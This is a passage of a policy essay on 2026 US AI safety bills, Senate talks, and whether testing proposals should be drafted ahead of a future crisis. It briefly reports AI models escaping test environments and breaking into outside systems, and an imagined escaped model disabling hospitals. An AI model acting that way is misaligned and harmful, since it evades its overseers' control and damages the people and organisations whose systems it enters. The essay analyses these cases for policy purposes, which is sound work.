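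| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

The yearly audit would check whether a company complied with the rules. The licensed organisations would have the harder task of judging whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. FDA officials developed a similar way to weigh the risks and benefits of medicines in the 1950s, without clear instructions from Congress.

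A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these organisations, but each developer would choose and hire its own, which could make the organisations reluctant to give a client bad news. The sponsors seem to have seen this problem, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the organisations are.

Under the bill, a company would not need permission to release a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas the 1938 drug law put the burden on the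 company.

The emergency power may be one of the newer parts, because it depends on the term "imminent catastrophic risk", which is not among the defined terms listed in Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office's summary of the June draft. The sponsors could have added the power because of Hugging Face's announcement, but critics such as LawAI had already asked for stronger federal powers. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption of state laws and dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers.

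### A testing law for an accident during a test

OpenAI was already testing its models when the incident happened. A rule requiring developers to test models before release would not have kept these models inside their test environment. It might lead to more tests of the kind that went wrong, unless it also covered how developers run them.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. Large developers' safety plans would have to cover the internal use of models as well as their release, and developers would have to report any loss of control to the government. But the harm known so far from the July incident is far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, so the emergency power would probably not have applied.

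Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add explicit rules on containment. These would cover the measures that keep a model inside its test environment, which the bill relied on the assumption that outside assessors would examine. He was still asking for advice on how to write the rules, and hoped that the House would amend the bill in committee in September. At the same event, Hugging Face's public policy manager asked for a standard way for companies to disclose such incidents.

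Subramanyam's task was harder than Copeland's after the elixir deaths in 1937. Copeland could require evidence of safety and leave officials to judge it, but containment rules have to describe good practice, and the leading companies had just failed at containment.

### OpenAI's "policy window"

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wanted Congress to pass them before it adjourned, and warned against letting "the perfect become the enemy of the good". The rules would include common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Companies would also have to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models had bypassed without permission.

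The last of these fits the July incident closely, but Lehane did not mention Hugging Face. He based his case for urgency on the abilities of OpenAI's new model, Astra, and on evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. He also used the word "window" differently from Kingdon. He meant the time before AI becomes too capable for existing institutions to govern, whereas Kingdon's window closes when politicians lose interest. Congress could easily lose interest while AI keeps advancing.

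OpenAI had its own reasons to want a law. Lehane argued that a technical lead would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to use it. The large vaccine makers of 1902 had reasoned similarly about federal inspection. Lehane also wanted the rules to apply only to the few companies building the most capable systems, which would include OpenAI but exempt smaller firms and most developers of open models. These interests do not make the statement insincere, and OpenAI had published its blueprint for a federal law six weeks before the incident became public.

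Lehane endorsed four California bills by name, including two on independent evaluators and auditors that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month. He did not endorse a specific bill in Congress and wrote only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which left the company free to oppose any particular bill.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a Senate bill. Gold's sources considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. Thune was the majority leader and Cruz chaired the commerce committee,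 so the bill had backing that most proposals lack.

People close to the talks said the resignation had largely motivated the bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). An insider's warning had apparently moved these senators more than the break-in, though the earlier incidents may have made the warning easier to believe.

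The draft would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act. It included a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The power to block models would have been closer to the FDA's gatekeeping power than anything in the July bills.

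Within a day of the first report, the senators disagreed about how far to go. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress.

Other senators tried to pass bills without a vote, which the Senate allows if no member objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this in mid-September with a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control, but the Senate blocked it. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI law "would be impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year. By 1 October a Republican objection had also stopped a Warner bill, apparently the Secure AI Development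 Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Neither bill came to an ordinary vote, so these failures do not show that a majority opposed either one.

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to schedule a vote on their 2025 bill. They wrote that incidents of AI agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past election day (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

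On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The FRONTIER Act would have made some of these measures compulsory. The accord may improve safety if the companies keep to it, but it could also help close the policy window.

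### Victims, supporters and a remedy

The incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and apparently unprecedented, and it revealed a possible future harm. The public and most policymakers seem to have learned of OpenAI's role at the same time. But the incident was a much weaker match for the conditions that made a law more likely after earlier disasters.

Like Three Mile Island, the incident had few visible victims, which weakened it as a focusing event. The models harmed companies, but nobody reported an injury and there was no damage to photograph. In July, some parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to senators about their children in support of a bill on children's online safety, but nobody could write a similar letter about the Hugging Face break-in.

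Blame was clearer because OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible and that it had left safeguards off. On 31 July, a group of watchdog organisations asked Congress to investigate.

An organised constituency existed, but its members wanted different things. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July about preserving the option to "buy time" as risks emerged. AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, praised the FRONTIER Act as the strongest safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. An alliance of the chipmaker Nvidia and its partners drew the opposite lesson from the incident, that defenders need more open tools. It pointed out that defenders had contained the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

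Most important, members of Congress had not agreed on a remedy. They were choosing between government testing, private audits, a kill switch and a power to block releases. They also disagreed about whether a federal law should preempt state laws. Preemption gives AI companies a reason to accept a federal law, much as the renewal of user fees gave drug companies a reason to accept the 2007 act. But it reduces support for the bill among people who trust the states more than Congress, and no deadline forces the two sides to agree.

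In the two-stage model of coupling, the incidents and warnings of 2026 opened an agenda window, but no decision window had opened by late November.

### After the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, noting that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's had done poorly. But it found little sign that AI had decided many votes outside some local contests, so new members may not feel they have a mandate to regulate it.

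The change in control does not remove the president's veto, and it may not settle which committee should write a law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported on 27 November that rivalry between committees was slowing the effort. One proposed solution was a special Senate committee on AI that could summon company executives. Lieu had earlier suggested a similar committee for the House.

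| Proposal | Who would check the models | Text older than July 2026 | Latest reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Department of Energy | All | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Great American AI Act | Outside auditors | All | Draft; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
| Secure AI Development Act | Federal testing framework | Probably part | Apparently blocked in the Senate by 1 October |
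| AI Kill Switch Act | No test or audit | Unclear | Lieu was still promoting it in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside auditors and licensed organisations | Most | Sponsors had released a revised outline by late November |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Not agreed | None published | Talks at a standstill in late September |

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, less than six months after Hugging Face's announcement. The drug laws of 1902 and 1938 both took longer than that to pass, so it is too early to call the incident a failed focusing event. The sponsors will have a better draft than they had in July, but they may need another reason for Congress to vote on it.

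## Should AI testing proposals be kept ready for a future crisis?

If the AI bills of 2026 fail, their sponsors can reuse the text. Many people who work on AI policy expect a worse incident than the July break-in and want testing proposals ready when it comes. That is a good reason to keep drafts up to date, but a weak one for postponing measures that Congress might pass without a crisis.

### The argument for readiness

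The argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI crisis is likely.
2. It will make legislators willing to pass laws that they now reject or ignore.
3. They will have too little time to write a good law from scratch.
4. Text that already exists will therefore shape the law they pass.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) makes this argument for international agreements. It admits that crises have not reliably produced good governance, but they often produce governance of some kind, and its quality depends heavily on earlier preparation. One of its examples is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used for cooling. A full draft, led by the United States, had existed for years before governments were ready to agree. No disaster prompted the agreement, so the example is better evidence that drafts help than that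 crises do.

According to gabsherm, congressional staff need to have seen a draft proposal before the crisis begins, and to know and trust the people who wrote it. The proposal should also be short enough to become the starting point for negotiations. AI companies have a head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, made preparing for a crisis its main strategy. It drafted legislation and discussed it with people in Congress. It also encouraged them to pass the legislation immediately, though it had little hope that they would. Other advocates expect a moment like February 2020, just before COVID-19 took over American politics. They want every AI policy organisation to pick the one to three crises it thinks most likely, write a list of specific tasks for each, and update the lists twice a year.

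China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). An emergency response plan is different from a draft law on testing, but officials who have a response plan know who should act first.

### Will people notice the crisis?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, challenges most of these premises in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. He thinks AI policy groups rely too much on a future shock they have not described in any detail.

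A clear shock may never come, or may come too late. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, small attacks could remain rare. The first serious one might then come from a determined group with the resources to do enormous damage. Other harms could build up too slowly to make headlines, for example if companies hired slightly fewer junior staff each year.

Leicht also thinks near misses have almost no political effect. If a test catches a dangerous model before release, or a supplier refuses an AI agent's suspicious order for a pathogen, few people will hear about it.

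*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, gives examples that support him, including some where the harm was real:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots against nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records.
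- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages. The disclosure appeared deep inside a 244-page document.

The July break-in injured nobody, yet it drew far more attention. On 3 August, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. The essay suggests that the incident drew this attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance.

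If that is right, Leicht is too pessimistic about near misses, but advocates depend on companies to publicise their own failures. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that dependence, though it would not guarantee that anyone outside the government paid attention.

### Will anyone know that AI was involved?

A testing bill is of little use in a crisis if investigators discover AI's role after attention has moved on. A cyberattack carried out with AI can look like the work of an unusually capable gang, and Leicht expects politicians to respond with security rules for power companies and other likely targets rather than rules for AI developers. The problem could be worse in a biological disaster. He points out that serious discussion of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory began only after the disease had killed millions of people.

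The source of the July incident was easy to identify. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent in its first statement. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. A criminal or a hostile government would not have come forward.

Leicht proposes investing in efforts to identify AI's part in a harm while people still care about it. Chatham House recommends forensic teams that can work across borders and joint investigations by allied governments, which could then announce the cause together. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argues that companies need systems that detect problems and staff who are clearly responsible for responding, as well as written policies.

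These are good solutions to late discovery, but governments and companies have to act on them before the crisis, because investigators cannot examine records that nobody kept.

### What if the first crisis is about something else?

AI developers work hardest to prevent the gravest harms, so lesser harms may be more likely to occur. Leicht suggests that the first AI crisis could be a wave of layoffs or a faked video that causes a stock market panic. Politicians facing mass layoffs would turn to unions and employers and would have little use for a bill on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

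He fears that this first crisis would also lock everyone into a position. Parties would choose sides and Congress might pass a law, leaving less room to respond to a more dangerous event later. He compares such a law to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a milder version of the same risk. If Congress passes a law on chatbots and children, politicians could say they have dealt with AI while harder questions remain unresolved.

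Something similar may already have happened with Mythos. In the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht said that federal AI policy had become far too focused on hacking because the first model to frighten officials was good at it. Giving defenders early access to such a model makes sense because they can fix their software before the public gets the model. The same delay would achieve little with a model good at designing pathogens, because nobody could develop and stockpile vaccines against all of them.

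The history of drug regulation is more encouraging than Leicht's analogy. Congress filled gaps in earlier drug laws in 1938, 1962 and 2007. But the 1938 law did not require proof that drugs worked, and Congress took 24 years to add that requirement. A gap that long in AI law could do far more damage if the technology keeps advancing quickly.

Leicht proposes that AI safety groups build broader coalitions with unions and critics of present-day AI, so that they still have influence if one of those allies' issues becomes the crisis. But Leicht had already warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that coalitions have drawbacks. After the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, opponents could portray the bill's supporters as people who wanted to slow down AI for their own benefit.

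Testing provisions may be easier to write as parts of other bills. Leicht suggests in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that a child safety law could require tests for models' tendency to deceive and flatter users, in place of age checks. Those tendencies matter well beyond children's use of chatbots. A short section like this could survive negotiations that would remove a separate chapter on catastrophic risk.

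### How much would a draft control?

Legislators wrote the new-drug clause of 1938 after the elixir deaths, so the drug laws do not support a claim as strong as gabsherm's, that existing proposals determine the content of crisis legislation "almost entirely". A law on testing AI might need more preparation than that clause did, because experts are still working out what the tests should be.

Even a careful draft might not survive public alarm. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, the outcome depends more on the economy and the general political mood than on the merits of a policy. He thinks safety rules need a precision that such politics rarely allows. For example, strict rules that apply only to released models would encourage companies to keep their most powerful systems for internal use, where outsiders know less about them. He would rather settle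 such questions before the public becomes involved, and keep drafts ready for issues where public attention is unavoidable.

Leicht acknowledges that this would leave the public with less say. It also depends on companies being willing to compromise when nobody is pressuring them. He replies that the prospect of harsher rules later should be enough pressure. The Senate talks that stalled in September 2026 suggest otherwise, although the public was paying attention by then.

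To make drafts more durable, Chatham House recommends that governments agree in advance on the main obligations and how to enforce them, preferably through existing bodies. The rest would come in separate parts that negotiators can choose from to suit the crisis, with a procedure for later amendments. This is sensible advice, but it makes the choice of what to settle in advance very important. A draft that specifies who may inspect a model will probably stay useful longer than one that specifies which danger inspectors must look for.

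### What does waiting cost?

Waiting for a crisis means accepting that people will be harmed first. More than 100 people died from the elixir before Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. After the July break-in, Common Dreams quoted Theo Bearman, a former British official who had worked on AI regulation, asking "What more evidence do we need". The objection is especially serious for AI because some supporters of a law fear a first disaster so large that nobody could pass laws after it.

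Supporters of immediate action add that a simple law could be useful. It could require a developer to consult at least one outside party, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before deploying a model that cost a billion dollars. These supporters think this would be better than nothing, even if experts still disagree about the ideal rule.

Leicht's 2024 essay makes the best case against pushing too early. A law against future dangers imposes its costs at once, while its benefits are hard to see. Advocates who had stressed the risk of AI-designed pathogens lost credibility when evidence suggested the risk was still limited. SB 1047 failed and left behind an organised opposition that knew which arguments worked.

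However, that defeat did less lasting damage than Leicht feared. California passed a milder law on frontier models the following year, and New York passed one too. Both laws require developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

Advocates can draft legislation for a future crisis and still campaign now, as CAIP did. The two conflict when advocates turn down a modest law because they expect a stronger one after a disaster, or when legislators use the prospect of a crisis as an excuse for doing nothing.

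A policy window may also open without a disaster. In January 2026 Leicht predicted a brief one after the midterm elections, when few members of the new Congress would be content to have done nothing about AI. He expected it to close once the presidential primary campaigns were fully under way, probably in late 2027, because candidates would then prefer to leave the issue unresolved so they could campaign on it. A party that wants to campaign on AI might do the same sooner. Still, advocates can prepare for this window with more confidence than for an accident, because they know when the new Congress begins.

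### Building capacity first

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a different kind of readiness, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend whatever is necessary on the ability to regulate well later. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers all take years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock both work at LawAI, the legal research group that criticised the Great American AI Act.

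Their proposals include:

- reports to the government on the risks and security of frontier models
- legal protection for employees who report serious dangers
- a permanent legal basis and more money for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre
- faster government hiring, and a "reserve corps" of outside experts to call on in an emergency
- independent audits, once reporting is working

Winter and Bullock argue that these measures would cost developers very little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The government would bear the main expense, and Britain already gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much as CAISI receives.

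The White House's reaction to Mythos supports their argument. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the administration overreacted because it had not built the capacity or expertise for a smaller intervention. A government that can test a model itself has options besides ignoring or restricting it.

Some critics worry that a stronger regulator will look for reasons to use its powers. Bullock (2026) accepts that this could happen but thinks companies might still prefer competent regulation to a clumsy response after a crisis. Others think the proposal is too weak, because reports and better staffing do not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Bullock replies that these critics should still prefer it to the present situation.

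Emergency powers are harder to agree on. Chatham House wants governments to prepare powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, such as the power to demand data or temporarily restrict an AI system, with courts able to review their use. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers off their list. They cite the US Department of War's contract dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials punished the company by misusing powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies.

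Caution about drafting emergency powers in advance is reasonable, but drafting them during an emergency is also risky. The bill that the US Treasury hurriedly drafted during the 2008 financial crisis would have barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions. Legislators are more likely to write good limits on such powers before anyone needs to use them.

Political support is the weakest part of radical optionality. In 2024 Leicht saw the new AI safety institutes as the main success of the period, because founding an institution provoked less opposition than passing regulation. Since then, gabsherm notes, the American institute has been restructured with a narrower mission, and other federal advisory bodies have closed or stopped working. A testing centre without a law behind it depends on each president's goodwill. Congress may neglect a bill to fund one, as it neglects other AI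 bills, because no event or deadline forces a vote.

### How quickly does a test requirement go out of date?

A draft kept for several years in case of a crisis may describe a technology that no longer exists. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underneath it. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but the threshold would still have looked badly outdated within months.

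Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can change a numerical cutoff faster than a legislature can. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs, such as a model reaching a certain skill level.

Flexibility has disadvantages too. Earlier versions of SB 1047 left the definition to a regulator, and legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to reassure small companies that the law would not apply to them. The US Supreme Court has also limited how much Congress can leave to agencies. Some choices are hard to update under any system. The European Union's AI Act lets officials decide which models pose the greatest risk, but it regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so developers often cannot tell whether changing an existing model creates a new one with its own legal duties.

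The tests can become outdated even faster than the definitions. A question that one generation of models can't answer may be easy for the next, and a test of hacking ability reveals little about a model's ability in biology. The 1962 drug law's general wording on evidence has lasted more than sixty years, but the FDA took seven years to start defining it in detail. A pre-drafted AI bill with general wording would need an agency that could fill in the details much faster.

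### One proposal, two crises

Suppose advocates draft a bill in 2027 modeled on the 1962 drug law. It would require a developer to get agency approval before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company.

| Part | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Scope | Developers that spend more than a set amount on AI; the agency can change the amount every year |
| Test standard | Tests for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control; the agency chooses the methods and revises them twice a year |
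| Responsible agency | CAISI, with a permanent basis in law |
| Staff | Faster hiring, higher pay and a reserve of outside experts |
| Funding | Five years of money, partly from fees on developers |
| Access | Models before approval, including versions without safeguards, and records of safety incidents |
| Review date | A public study of the law's effects after three years, with no automatic expiry |

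In the first imaginary crisis, an unreleased model escapes from an American developer's test environment and disables the computers of forty hospitals for two days. Several patients die. The developer admits responsibility within a week.

This crisis has identifiable victims and a company to blame, and the public learns of AI's role at once, so Congress would probably take up the draft quickly. But, as with the July break-in, an approval rule would not have helped, because the developer was still testing the model.

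Legislators would therefore need to add rules on containment, such as a requirement to run hacking tests only on computers with no connection to the internet. If the proposal already had an optional section on this, Congress could use it. Otherwise members would have to write one within weeks, probably with help from the company whose model had escaped. The access provisions would be useful immediately, because CAISI could examine the developer's records to find out how the model got out.

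In the second crisis, a small group spreads a modified virus that kills several thousand people. Doctors identify the disease within weeks. Investigators take another fourteen months to discover that the group used an open-weight model, which it had downloaded from a foreign company and stripped of its safeguards.

Congress would spend the first months on vaccines, hospitals, laboratories and the companies that sell DNA. Nobody would have an obvious reason to mention AI testing. By the time AI's role became known, Congress might already have passed its main response, and attention might have moved to the economy or the next election.

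Even if the window were still open, the draft would fit the crisis poorly. American approval rules would have limited power over a foreign developer, and no agency could recall copies people had already downloaded. The biological tests could help stop a similar American model in future. CAISI would also need to work with health officials, whom the draft does not mention.

A much shorter text, such as a single clause ready to attach to any public health bill, would have been more useful in this case. It could have required investigators of a suspicious outbreak to check whether AI had helped cause it and to bring in CAISI's staff. That might have cut the fourteen months to a few months.

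The scope and the test standard would need rewriting after one crisis or the other. CAISI would need its staff, money and access to records before either crisis began. Assembling a team of experienced testers takes much longer than amending a definition. Advocates therefore gain most from getting the provisions for staff, money and access passed early, even in a small bill, and keeping the rest as separate sections that they revise as the technology changes.
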